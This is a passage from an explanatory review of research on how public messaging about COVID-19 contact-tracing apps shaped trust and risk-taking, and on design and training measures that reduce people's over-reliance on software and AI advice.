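Praise alone was the most reassuring, as one would expect if messages create trust. But showing that the two messages had different effects would require comparing the two groups directly. It is not enough that one result was significant at the 1% level and the other at the 10% level.

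Mentioning drawbacks did not put people off, but the evidence that the balanced message made them more willing to download the app is modest (p = 0.07). Ayres and colleagues suggest that people may find a message more credible if it admits weaknesses, and that governments which only praised their apps may have chosen the wrong way to maximise downloads.

People who were reassured worried less but did not plan to take more risks. Ayres and colleagues count the lower worry as a benefit, because the pandemic was badly affecting people's mental health. But the result does not show that reassurance is harmless, because the experiment was not a good test of whether an app makes people careless. The researchers assumed that participants did not have a contact-tracing app, and asked about the coming week. People who had only read about an app had no new protection that week, so they had no reason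 to go to more parties.

A week later, 1,303 people returned for the second part and first reported what they had done that week. The groups had behaved similarly, except that people who had read about the apps had worn masks more often than those who had not. That is the opposite of carelessness, but it is hard to see why a short text about apps would have this effect. With several behaviours compared, one difference could be due to chance.

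The researchers then asked everyone to imagine having the app. Some participants saw a green screen with a smiling face, saying they had taken fewer risks than average. Others saw an orange screen saying they had taken more, or a red one warning that they could be a "superspreader". A fourth group saw no message. People who saw the superspreader warning said they would go to fewer gatherings, see fewer people at risk and stay at home more. The green and orange screens had no clear effect on these plans overall. Since everyone imagined having the app, this part of the study could not compare people with an app to people without one.

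The experiment's closest measure of over-trust was a set of statements adapted from research on drugs that prevent HIV, including one about whether the app reduced the need to wear masks. Ayres and colleagues conclude that disclosing drawbacks and warning about dangerous behaviour made people less optimistic about the app's protection. This supports the idea that a balanced message can moderate trust. But less optimism is better only if people were too optimistic to begin with, and the experiment did not compare their answers with how well any real app worked.

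### Stating how often an app fails

The drawbacks mentioned in that experiment were general. An official who admitted that an app would miss most exposures might lose far more users. Kaptchuk, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) studied this in *How good is good enough for COVID19 apps?*, using surveys of 4,615 Americans.

In the first survey, between 70% and 80% of people said they would install an app that was perfectly accurate, perfectly private or both. Other polls, which did not mention accuracy or privacy, had found that 50% to 60% would install one. People were less willing to install an app that occasionally missed an exposure than one that occasionally gave a false alarm. Nearly a third said their decision would depend on how likely such errors were, which the slogans did not mention.

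In the second survey, participants imagined being exposed 100 times in a year. Public health workers would detect one of those exposures, and an app would detect 10, 50 or 90. Each extra exposure detected raised the odds of a person installing the app by about 1%. At that rate, raising detection from 10 to 50 would increase the odds by roughly half. Even so, many people would have accepted a fairly inaccurate app.

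These results fit those of Ayres and colleagues better than they seem to. Kaptchuk and colleagues compared imperfect apps with a perfect one, while Ayres and colleagues compared a balanced message with no message. People may already assume that an app has faults, so hearing about some of them does little to discourage them, but a promise of perfection still makes the app more attractive. Both studies measured only what people said they would do, and usually fewer people follow through than say they will.

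One question in the second survey also blurred the claims about protection. It said that 30 of every 1,000 people without the app would catch the virus, and gave a lower number for people with it. The researchers call this a public health benefit, but participants would naturally have read it as protection for themselves. Willingness to install rose by about 5% for each 1% reduction in infections, much more than for each extra exposure detected. The promise that an app prevents infection thus seems persuasive, which may help explain why politicians made it.

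Dooley, Turjeman and colleagues (2022), in *Field Evidence of the Effects of Privacy, Data Transparency, and Pro-social Appeals*, ran 14 versions of a Google advertisement for Louisiana's app in February 2021. Google displayed the advertisements about 7 million times. Some began with "Reduce COVID infections", an appeal to the common good, and others with "Get notified of COVID exposure". Significantly more people clicked on the appeal to the common good, and adding a statement about privacy made it even more effective. Zimmermann and colleagues cite a German study that also found appeals to the benefit for society most helpful in increasing uptake.

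This is encouraging, because "reduce infections" is closer to what an app can do than "it protects you". But the experiment counted clicks, and nobody knows how many of the people who clicked installed the app. The personal appeal also promised only a notification, so the experiment does not show how the common-good appeal would have done against a slogan like Morrison's. Even a good message may achieve little. Dooley and colleagues describe a German experiment in which a video about the Corona-Warn-App had no effect on how many people installed it, although the video combined an appeal to the common good with information on privacy and how the app worked.

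None of the 14 advertisements mentioned how many exposures the app would detect. The experiment therefore shows how to attract users without promising them personal protection, but it does not show what those users later believed.

### Product names and a missing test

A product's name is also a public message, and research on cars has measured its effect on beliefs more directly. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, published a survey of about 2,000 drivers, who were given only the names of five driver-assistance systems. All five systems required the driver to keep watching the road, but 48% of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Autopilot, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the others.

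One of the others was Super Cruise, which General Motors did design for hands-free driving on certain roads. People were therefore more confident about going hands-free with Tesla's Autopilot, which required hands on the wheel, than with Super Cruise, which did not. The name may not be the only reason, because many drivers had probably formed an opinion of Autopilot from the news. To separate the effect of the name from that of the reputation, researchers would have to test the same unfamiliar system under different names.

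The car survey measured what people thought they could safely stop doing. None of the studies of contact-tracing messages measured this and compared it with how well a real app performed. Kaptchuk and colleagues told people how accurate an app was, so they could not find out what people would have assumed. Ayres and colleagues measured worry and optimism, but people who worry less because of an app may be right to do so if it works. The Belgian and German surveys measured belief in an app's effectiveness, which is too vague to compare with a detection rate.

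Researchers could directly test whether a slogan raises trust in an app by showing one group a slogan such as "It protects you", another a plain description of what the app does, and a third nothing. They would then ask each group how many of 100 exposures to infected people the app would detect, and how likely it is that someone who received no alert all week had been exposed. If the first group gave much higher detection rates than the others, the slogan would have raised trust. The researchers could check whether that trust was excessive by comparing the answers with a measured rate, which was about 10 in 100 for app users in Leuven.

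## Whether app users became less careful

Overestimating a contact-tracing app does little harm if the user still wears a mask and avoids crowds. Critics of the apps feared that users would drop such precautions. Researchers in Germany, Japan and the Netherlands looked for this, and most found no sign of it in the average user. One study did find that the people who thought most highly of the app became less careful.

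### Risk compensation and automation bias

Risk compensation means taking more risk because one feels better protected. For example, Anna might install a contact-tracing app, feel safer and start going to parties again, even before the app has shown her anything. She would show automation bias if she developed a cough a few days after an evening in a crowded bar but decided not to take a test because her phone had shown no alert. She would be relying on the lack of an alert instead of the evidence she already had.

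Automation bias and risk compensation occur together when a user assumes that no alert means no exposure and then drops a precaution. After a week without an alert, Anna might mistakenly conclude that she hadn't been exposed (automation bias) and visit her grandmother without a mask (risk compensation). At the detection rates researchers measured, the lack of an alert that week hardly lowered the chance that she had been exposed.

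Risk compensation is not always a mistake. A vaccinated person can reasonably see more friends than before. What matters is whether the extra risk is larger than the protection. If a tool removes a share p of someone's risk, and that person then increases their exposure by a share k, their new risk as a multiple of the old one is

(1 − p) × (1 + k)

| Tool | Risk removed (p) | Extra exposure (k) | Change in risk | Extra exposure that cancels the benefit |
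|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 4% | 10% | Up 6% | 4% |
| Strong | 80% | 10% | Down 78% | 400% |

A small change in behaviour can therefore cancel the benefit of a weak tool, but people would have to become extremely reckless to cancel that of a strong one. For a contact-tracing app, the calculation must also include other people, who get most of the benefit and would share the harm.

### Less care among enthusiastic users

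The main evidence of risk compensation comes from Wolf, Trang and colleagues (2024), in *The technology-behavioral compensation effect*. They start from the idea that people weigh the benefits of a precaution against its drawbacks. If an app seems to have removed part of the risk, other precautions have less risk left to reduce, and some no longer seem worth the trouble.

For example, suppose someone thinks a party carries a 2% chance of infection and counts an infection as a loss of 100. The expected loss is 2. If the party is worth only 1.5 to them, they stay at home. If they then believe that the app halves the risk, the expected loss falls to 1 and they go. Their reasoning is sound, but their belief is false if the app does nothing to make that party safer.

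Wolf and colleagues tested their model using several waves of data on contact-tracing apps. People who thought the app was very useful, or who used it actively, cut back on other precautions such as social distancing after adopting the app. The researchers note that this is awkward for developers, who normally want people to find an app useful and use it a lot.

This result is about particular users, so it does not show that people became less careful on average. Researchers also cannot randomly assign who finds an app useful. Those who did may have been unusually careful to begin with, and so had more precautions to drop as people grew tired of the pandemic. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare them with people who started out equally careful but did not have the app.

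### Less time out of home in Japan

A Japanese study suggests the opposite. Shoji, Cato and colleagues (2022), in *Mobile health technology as a solution to self-control problems*, surveyed 4,379 people aged 20 to 69, of whom 637 had installed COCOA. They asked how long people spent away from home on a typical day off, at two points before the app's release and two after. They gave more weight to non-users who resembled the users in age, education, personality, trust in government and other characteristics.

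| Spent more than two hours out on a day off | App users | Similar non-users |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | 82% | 76% |
| February 2020 | 75% | 68% |
| December 2020 | 59% | 59% |
| February 2021 | 57% | 55% |

App users went out more than similar non-users before the app's release, but the gap almost disappeared afterwards. Shoji and colleagues estimate that having the app made users 5.9 percentage points less likely to spend more than two hours out. Users still went out slightly more than non-users in February 2021, so someone who looked only at that month might have concluded that the app made them careless.

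The researchers call the effect large because they put the total fall among users at 18.4 points. That number seems to include February 2020, before the app existed. The two later figures average 24 points below December 2019, so the app would account for about a quarter of the fall.

They considered four ways in which an app could change behaviour:

| Explanation | Users who receive a warning | Users who receive none |
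|---|---|---|
| They follow the request to stay at home | Go out less | No change |
| They learn about their own risk | Go out less | Go out more |
| The warning reminds them of the danger | Go out less | No change |
| They use the app to discipline themselves | Go out less | Go out less |

In the second explanation, the app reassures users, as critics feared. In the fourth, the app is a commitment device, something people adopt to give themselves a reason to resist a temptation. A warning could mean missing work, worrying about infection and facing disapproval from colleagues, so users may stay away from crowded places to avoid getting one.

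The survey did not record who had received a warning, so the researchers looked at people who should not have received one because they had neither caught COVID-19 nor been in close contact with a case. Users in this group were still 5 to 6 points less likely to go out for long. The change was 9 to 11 points among people who rated their self-control as below average, and less than one point among the rest. Both results fit the commitment explanation.

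However, they do not rule out that some users felt safer while others became more disciplined, because the averages show only the net effect. Among people with better self-control, the estimate for December 2020 is compatible with anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 5.

The timing of the surveys is a bigger weakness. The comparison assumes that users and similar non-users would have changed their behaviour by the same amount without the app. The researchers checked this for the period between December 2019 and February 2020, when Japan had barely begun to respond to the virus. They had no figures for the spring of 2020, after the pandemic had begun but before the app existed. Users may have reacted more strongly to the pandemic than non-users, both by staying in and by installing the app. The researchers' sensitivity analysis suggests that such hidden differences would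 have to be substantial to explain the result, but it is not a substitute for data from that spring.

In December 2020, a fault in COCOA's Android version prevented users from receiving warnings. They did not know this, so any change in their behaviour must have come from having the app or believing in it. The estimated effect was a little smaller in February 2021 (5.1 points, down from 6.7). Shoji and colleagues suggest that news of the fault may have contributed, although Japan was also under a state of emergency by then.

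### Worry, distress and confidence in the app

If people take more risks because they feel protected, users should become less worried about the virus. Oldeweme tested this in *The Role of Transparency, Trust, and Social Influence on Uncertainty Reduction* by surveying 1,003 Germans in the week before the Corona-Warn-App came out and again four weeks after. App use was associated with a fall in concern about privacy (a standardised coefficient of 0.22, where 0 means no relationship) and in concern that the app would not work properly (0.17). App use had practically no relationship with concern about COVID-19 (0.01, p = 0.72).

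So users became more confident in the app without feeling safer from the virus. Their confidence is a little troubling, because they could hardly tell whether the app was detecting exposures. The survey did not measure whether they took fewer precautions.

Kawakami, Sasaki and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Downloading a Government-Issued COVID-19 Contact Tracing App*, found a similar pattern in Japan. They surveyed 902 employees in May 2020, before COCOA's release, and again in August. Allowing for their answers in May, 42.2% of those who downloaded the app had at least mild psychological distress in August, compared with 49.6% of those who did not. But 61.9% of both groups were worried about COVID-19.

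The researchers had expected the absence of notifications to reassure users. Since worry did not fall, they suggest that installing the app gave people a sense of control, or that friends and colleagues thought better of them for it. People whose mental health was improving may also have been more likely to install it. The study was too small to rule out a moderate difference in worry, and it found no difference in severe distress.

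*The role of mobile health technologies in promoting COVID-19 prevention* (Katusiime, Tumuhimbise and colleagues, 2022), a review of 13 studies, linked contact-tracing apps to lower perceived risk. This finding seems to rest largely on one German survey of 349 people. The survey took place at a single time, so it cannot show whether the app reduced people's concern, as risk compensation would predict, or whether less concerned people had installed it. The review also linked health technologies in general, including text messages and social media, to more precautions.

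### What Dutch users said

*Eindrapportage CoronaMelder Evaluatie* (van der Laan, van der Waal and de Wit, 2021) reports a March 2021 survey of 1,368 people about the Dutch app, CoronaMelder. The survey included the most direct question about false security, which was whether by using the app "I can be less strict about observing the other measures" (English version from the LISS Data Archive). Only 4.3% thought this was possibly or certainly true, and 87.3% said it was certainly not.

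Many more people, 29.8%, thought that using the app possibly or certainly lowered their own risk of infection. Most of them apparently did not take this as a reason to be less careful, since users and non-users reported following the rules about equally well, except that users washed their hands more often. Van der Laan and colleagues consider risk compensation unlikely, but call the 29.8% somewhat worrying.

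Few people will tell a researcher that an app entitles them to ignore the rules, and someone who gradually starts standing closer to others may never have decided to. The 4.3% is therefore better evidence of what people approved of than of how they behaved.

The master's thesis *Modelling adaptive behaviour to predict the effectiveness of contact-tracing apps* (Costanzo, 2021) tested a stronger theory, risk homeostasis. It holds that people have a level of risk they are willing to accept, and that when something makes them safer, they adjust their behaviour to return to that level. In a survey of 776 Dutch people, CoronaMelder users followed the rules somewhat more than non-users, and the analysis found no effect of the app on perceived threat or behaviour. However, the statistical model fitted the data poorly, so this is weak evidence that the app had no effect.

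### Careful people and unreliable answers

Comparing users with non-users can hide risk compensation, because careful people were more likely to install the apps. *Predicting Public Uptake of Digital Contact Tracing During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a survey in Singapore, found that people who had already changed more of their habits were more likely to use TraceTogether. They tended to use hand sanitiser, avoid public transport and prefer outdoor places. If such people relaxed a little after installing the app, they could still be more careful than non-users. In Germany, the Hertie School's *How effective is Germany's COVID-19 contact tracing app* reports that people at higher risk of exposure underused the app.

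People also misreport what they do. According to VoxEU's *Economic incentives and regulation increase COVID-19 app effectiveness*, 46.5% of people in a Swiss survey said they used the SwissCovid app, when actual use was 21%. The survey may have attracted more users than average, but the article suggests that many people said yes because they felt they ought to. If only 21 of every 46.5 claimed users were real, and the others behaved like non-users, the survey would show a true 10-point difference in behaviour as about 4.5 points. People who exaggerate their use of an app may exaggerate their hand-washing too, which would make users look more careful than they are.

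Users' intentions are also a poor guide to what they do. In the Dutch survey, 90% of users said they would stay at home for as long as a warning advised, even without symptoms. Of the 46 people who had received a warning, 72% said they had often, usually or always done so.

Rules and infection rates also changed between surveys. If a government reopens restaurants a month after launching an app, its users will go out more whether or not they feel protected. Following the same people over time accounts for lasting differences between them, but researchers also need to know what non-users in the same region were doing, and Shoji and colleagues had that comparison.

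None of this deals with people who install an app because they have just become more worried. To address that, researchers could offer randomly chosen people money to install it. The Hertie School reports that even small payments greatly increased downloads in Germany, so this would have been feasible. Researchers would then compare everyone they had offered money, including those who ignored the offer, with everyone they had not.

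Suppose the payment raises installation from 20% to 50%, and 1.5 percentage points more people go to parties in the paid group. If the money affects behaviour only through the app, the extra 30% of people who installed it must account for the difference, so the effect on them is 1.5 ÷ 0.3 = 5 points. If about half of people go to parties, the study would need roughly 17,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the 1.5-point difference. Phone location data or direct observation could replace people's own accounts, with some loss of privacy.

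### Masks, helmets and HIV prevention

The argument that protection makes people less careful is much older than health apps. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car safety rules had saved few lives because drivers responded by driving more dangerously. People have since raised similar objections to bicycle helmets, masks and drugs that prevent HIV. The evidence differs from one kind of protection to another, so Van der Laan and colleagues go too far when they write that researchers have refuted the theory several times. They cite a 2016 article by Barry Pless with "rebutted" in its title.

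The evidence for it is weakest for helmets. In 2019 Mahsa Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of whether cyclists who wear helmets take more risks. Eighteen did not support the idea, three had mixed results, and two, both from the same laboratory, supported it. In many studies, helmet wearers cycled more safely. Most of this evidence has the same weakness as the app surveys, since cautious cyclists are probably more likely to buy helmets.

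The results on masks depend on which precaution researchers measured. Eleni Mantzari and colleagues noted in 2020 that several randomised trials of masks had also recorded hand-washing, and that people who wore masks did not wash their hands less. But in 2021 Youpei Yan and colleagues used phone location data to study American mask mandates, and found that people spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home a day and visited restaurants more. Both findings could be right, because staying at home is much harder than washing one's hands, so people have more to gain from giving it up. The mandates may also have persuaded people that going out was safe because others would be wearing masks.

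Drugs that prevent HIV provide some of the better evidence for risk compensation. In 2018 Michael Traeger and colleagues combined studies in which men who have sex with men knew they were taking the drugs. Diagnoses of rectal chlamydia rose, and most of the studies that measured condom use found signs of a decline. More frequent testing may explain part of the rise in diagnoses. But even a real change in behaviour would be a poor reason to withhold the drugs. If the drugs remove 99% of the risk of HIV, someone who doubles their exposure has only 2% of their original risk, although they are not protected from other infections.

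### Withholding or promoting an app

An app that detects few exposures has much less margin than a drug like that, so if its users became even slightly less careful, they might cancel its benefits. This would be a good reason to withhold the app if there were strong evidence that the average user became less careful. The Japanese and Dutch studies found no sign of this, and the Japanese one suggests that some users became more careful. Wolf and colleagues' result is a better argument against exaggerating what an app can do than for withholding it, because the people who cut back on precautions were those who thought the app very useful or used it actively.

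Researchers give conflicting advice on whether to promote the apps as protecting the user. Researchers at the University of Basel recommended emphasising that an app can reduce the user's own risk of getting sick, because they found the benefit to society less motivating. Van der Laan and colleagues advise telling people clearly that using the app does not make them less likely to catch the virus. In the Louisiana advertisements, the appeal to the common good drew more clicks, which suggests that governments could follow van der Laan and colleagues' advice and still attract users.

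In Univers' *CoronaMelder research* (2021), Van der Laan's colleague Jan de Wit gave another reason for restraint, saying that it was "not wise for the government to make all kinds of promises" before anyone had shown that the app worked. De Wit worried that broken promises would make people distrust the government.

Making the app more demanding could strengthen the self-discipline that Shoji and colleagues describe, because people would try harder to avoid a warning with heavier consequences. The researchers acknowledge that it would also discourage people from installing the app, which would then detect fewer exposures for everyone else.

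## Design and training measures that reduce over-reliance

Making people distrust software is an easy way to reduce over-reliance, but it also makes them reject good advice. Suppose a warning makes the user in the earlier example, who follows 6 of 10 wrong outputs and 81 of 90 right ones, 20 percentage points less likely to follow any output. The user would then follow 4 wrong outputs and 63 right ones, avoiding 2 errors but rejecting 18 more correct outputs. A better measure would reduce reliance on wrong outputs by the same amount without reducing reliance on right ones.

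| | Wrong outputs followed | Right outputs followed | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 6 of 10 | 81 of 90 | 85 |
| Warning that causes general distrust | 4 of 10 | 63 of 90 | 69 |
| Measure that improves judgement | 4 of 10 | 81 of 90 | 87 |

The warning prevents two errors and causes 18 new ones, so it would be worth having only if following a wrong output did more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A quick test of any measure is to subtract the share of wrong outputs people follow from the share of right outputs they follow. The gap is 30 percentage points with or without the warning, and 50 with the better measure.

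Some causes of over-reliance, such as a workload that leaves no time to check, are beyond the reach of any screen or training course.

### Making people answerable for the result

Making people accountable should help if they check less because the software seems to share the responsibility. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 with students in a flight simulator. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer automation bias errors.

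In a 1998 experiment by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, however, making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. Perhaps most pilots already felt about as accountable as an experimenter could make them. Careful people may both check more and feel more responsible, so the feeling itself may not prevent the errors.

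The pilots also tended to "remember" expected signals that had not appeared. Staff who confirm on a form that they checked the software could therefore be sincere but wrong.

The effect of accountability also depends on what people have to justify. A doctor who must justify every departure from the software's recommendation, but never has to justify following it, has a reason to accept wrong advice. In the students' simulator, checking the instruments carried little risk of rejecting good advice because the instruments were always right, but a mammogram is rarely so clear.

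### Practice with planted failures

Ordinary practice with reliable software teaches people that checking is unnecessary. Trainers can counter this by making the software fail on purpose. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tried this with 24 people who were learning to run a simulated industrial process. Those who experienced a few failures during training later checked the software's recommendations more thoroughly, but still not thoroughly enough. Airport security uses a similar method on the job, inserting fake images of weapons into baggage scans and telling screeners when they miss one.

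Failures can also put people off a useful tool. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, gave 577 people an AI tool for making diagrams that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used it less, which is sensible if the tool fails that often in normal use. But a trainee who sees ten planted errors in an afternoon may end up trusting the software far too little. Trainers should at least tell trainees afterwards which errors were planted and how often real ones occur.

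Teaching people where the software fails probably helps more. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which participants read descriptions of the cases an AI tended to get wrong. In three kinds of task, these descriptions made people better at spotting errors and at deciding when to rely on the AI. General knowledge of AI seems to protect people less. The physicians in Pakistan still did worse with faulty advice, despite their course on AI.

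### Deciding before seeing the output

Designers can also add a step that makes it harder to accept an answer without thinking, which psychologists call a cognitive forcing function. The idea came from medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes how people in those fields use checklists or have to name an alternative diagnosis before they settle on one.

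*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known test with AI. It analysed the answers of 199 people who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI's suggestions were right 75% of the time. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice, wait, or ask before they saw the suggestion.

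| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it picked the wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to think prevented many errors when the AI was wrong, but hardly changed their overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a 19-point improvement on those should have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points. It rose by only 1, so people did roughly 5 points worse when the AI was right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) also describes forcing as reducing reliance on both right and wrong advice.

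People who enjoy hard thinking gained most. When the AI was wrong, they did better at the whole task, including the replacement, while other participants' improvement could have been due to chance. The designs people liked and trusted least also led to the best performance when the AI was wrong, so a company that chooses a design by customer satisfaction may well choose one that is less effective in those cases.

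Recent trials are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. None of the three forcing steps tested reduced the influence of biased AI recommendations. In the mammography experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, it also made little difference whether radiologists rated the image before or after seeing the advice.

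*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared showing doctors an AI's opinion before and after they wrote down their own. Seventy American doctors diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who wrote down their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Without AI the score was 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better, by about 9 points.

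But this advice contained no planted errors, and the AI scored almost 90% by itself. Having doctors decide first could therefore prevent few errors, and it gave them an answer of their own to stick to. Cognitive forcing makes most sense where the software is often wrong or a missed error would do great harm. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using it only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision.

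### Explanations and citations

Explanations meant to help users judge whether an AI's advice is sound may just make the advice more convincing. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports much the same pattern for an AI that used several kinds of data. Some participants saw only its overall advice, while others also saw what each kind of data suggested, with written explanations. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's figures, which imply that the AI was wrong in a quarter of trials.

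| | Overall advice only | With details and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 68% | 77% |
| Wrong advice followed | 56% | 64% |
| Right to follow or reject the advice | 62% | 67% |

The improvement in the bottom row came mostly from people becoming more willing to follow the AI, which helped because it was usually right. Their judgement improved little, since the gap between how often they followed right and wrong advice grew only from 11 points to 13. If the AI had been wrong half of the time, the same behaviour would have improved their decisions by less than one point.

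Explanations can do more harm than good. In a randomised trial with junior medical students, misleading AI explanations significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations gave no significant improvement over none, according to the news report *Study* (Solan, 2026). Experienced people can also be misled. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Showing the clinicians a visual explanation of each recommendation did not remove the harm.

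Explanations do help when they make checking easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 people, using mazes with AI-suggested solutions. Explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the maze. The checking rule predicts this, because a good explanation lowers c, the effort a check takes. If the AI draws its route through a difficult maze, anyone can see where the line crosses a wall. A written description of the route would take too long to check to be worthwhile. Heatmaps may have made checking easier in the same way in the mammography experiment, where they seemed to halve the share of wrong advice that radiologists followed.

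Citations should also make checking easier, but they can mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer questions about skin diseases, first alone and then with CORA, a program that cites its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

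The physicians also rated whether each source supported CORA's answer, and these ratings were closely related to what they did next.

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Took right advice after a wrong first answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Gave up a right first answer when CORA was wrong | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Paying attention to the sources was reasonable, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most physicians found a supporting source and on 66% of the others. But when a wrong answer seemed to have support, most physicians who had been right switched to it. The sources may not be the only reason they switched, since a physician who already found CORA's answer plausible could have read them more generously. There were also only 48 cases in which a physician was right and CORA was wrong.

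### Uncertainty displays and warnings

A program could also show users how far to trust each answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) used a randomised experiment with 400 people to compare three ways of doing this or prompting people to think. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from a law school entrance test, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made about half of the advice wrong. One group saw a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A second saw the model's lower-confidence words in red or pink. A third saw an argument for an answer but had to work out which answer it supported.

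| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlighting, implicit answers and the disclaimer all reduced over-reliance, but the first two also seem to have made people reject more good advice. Only the disclaimer clearly improved people's judgement, and it made no clear difference in a second task, where they estimated how many beans were in a jar. In that task, leaving the answer implicit cut the share of people who moved at all towards good advice from 91% to 67%. Some probably decided that doing the remaining sum was not worth the trouble.

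The highlighting had a more basic problem, because the probability a language model gives to a word doesn't reliably show whether the facts are right. Displaying confidence helps only if it is lower when the software is wrong, and the chatbots that misjudged psychiatric emergencies reported high confidence every time. More informative numbers can produce better results. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and resist it when it was wrong. Having the AI ask questions that made people reflect on its suggestion also helped, although they still tended to follow some wrong advice.

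The disclaimer's success is surprising because most evidence on general warnings is discouraging. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students saw an argument for the other, attributed to ChatGPT. They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with a prominent warning and 15.3% without one.

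The margin of error is wide enough that the warning could have roughly halved or doubled the number of changes. The students also took little notice of ChatGPT to begin with, so there was little over-reliance for a warning to reduce. The researchers had deliberately made both diagnoses plausible, so a change of mind was not necessarily a mistake. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others. This difference could be chance, but the warning may have made a few of them think harder.

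A warning may also lose its effect with repetition. Participants in the experiment by Bo and colleagues saw the disclaimer only a few times, but someone who uses a chatbot every day sees the same line thousands of times. A disclaimer may even reassure some people. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a survey of 52 people, some participants took a disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest about its limits. But the survey measured only what people said, and they rated a disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5 on average even when there was no disclaimer, so the ratings are weak evidence.

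Blanchard and colleagues conclude from their review that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects, and that saying where a system tends to fail is more promising. This makes sense because "this chatbot can make mistakes" applies equally to every answer and doesn't help users tell good answers from bad ones, whereas "this chatbot often underestimates asthma attacks" helps them know when to check.

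### A second reader or a second system

Another person or program can catch an error that the user has missed if they do not make the same error, which depends heavily on whether they work separately. If a program leaves 10 of 100 cancers unmarked, then at the rates in the British mammography experiment, a second reader who has not seen the program's output would find about five of the 10, and one who has seen it would find about two.

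Reading images independently of the program can also lead to more false alarms. In the same experiment, readers without the program recalled healthy women whose images had no marks twice as often as readers who used it. If a clinic recalled every woman flagged by either the program or the reader, it would worry many healthy people, so someone has to settle the disagreements.

A second AI system's agreement with the first can be much weaker evidence than it seems, because two systems that learned from similar data may well make the same mistake. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answered questions with help from AI systems. Wrong advice led them to give up a correct answer only 1.7% of the time, but the rate rose to more than 10% when the AIs agreed on a wrong answer. When one AI confirmed a team's own wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time.

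An AI that has seen the doctor's answer is not independent either. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who decided first pasted their answers into the program along with the case. The program had instructions to analyse the case by itself before considering the doctor's view, but the transcripts suggest that its "independent" analysis often echoed the doctor's. The simplest remedy is to withhold the doctor's answer from the AI until it has given its own.

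### Rewriting a contact-tracing screen

A contact-tracing app that shows "You are safe" on a green background encourages omission errors. If Anna develops a cough a few days after an evening in a crowded bar, the screen gives her a reason not to take a test. The example wording below is for an imaginary app that, like Coronalert in Leuven, Belgium, alerts roughly one in ten exposed users. No trial has tested the complete screen, but there is some evidence for parts of it.

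| Purpose | New wording | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Say what the app measured | "No warnings in the past 14 days. This covers only people who use the app and reported a positive test." | The Swiss and Austrian apps used "no warnings", but its effect on users' beliefs is untested |
| Say what it did not measure | "Most people who are exposed get no warning. In a study of this app, 9 in 10 did not." | Indirect: describing where an AI fails helped in other tasks, and mentioning an app's drawbacks made people less optimistic about it |
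| Say what to do regardless | "If you have symptoms, take a test. Wear a mask when you visit someone at high risk." | Untested in this form |
| Show that the app is working | "Self-test passed today at 08:10. This does not mean that you have not been exposed." | Untested |

The background should be a neutral colour, since people may notice green before they read anything. The line about what to do matters most, because it gives Anna the right advice even if she ignores the numbers. It should also change with the official guidance and the infection rate, or users may learn to skip it.

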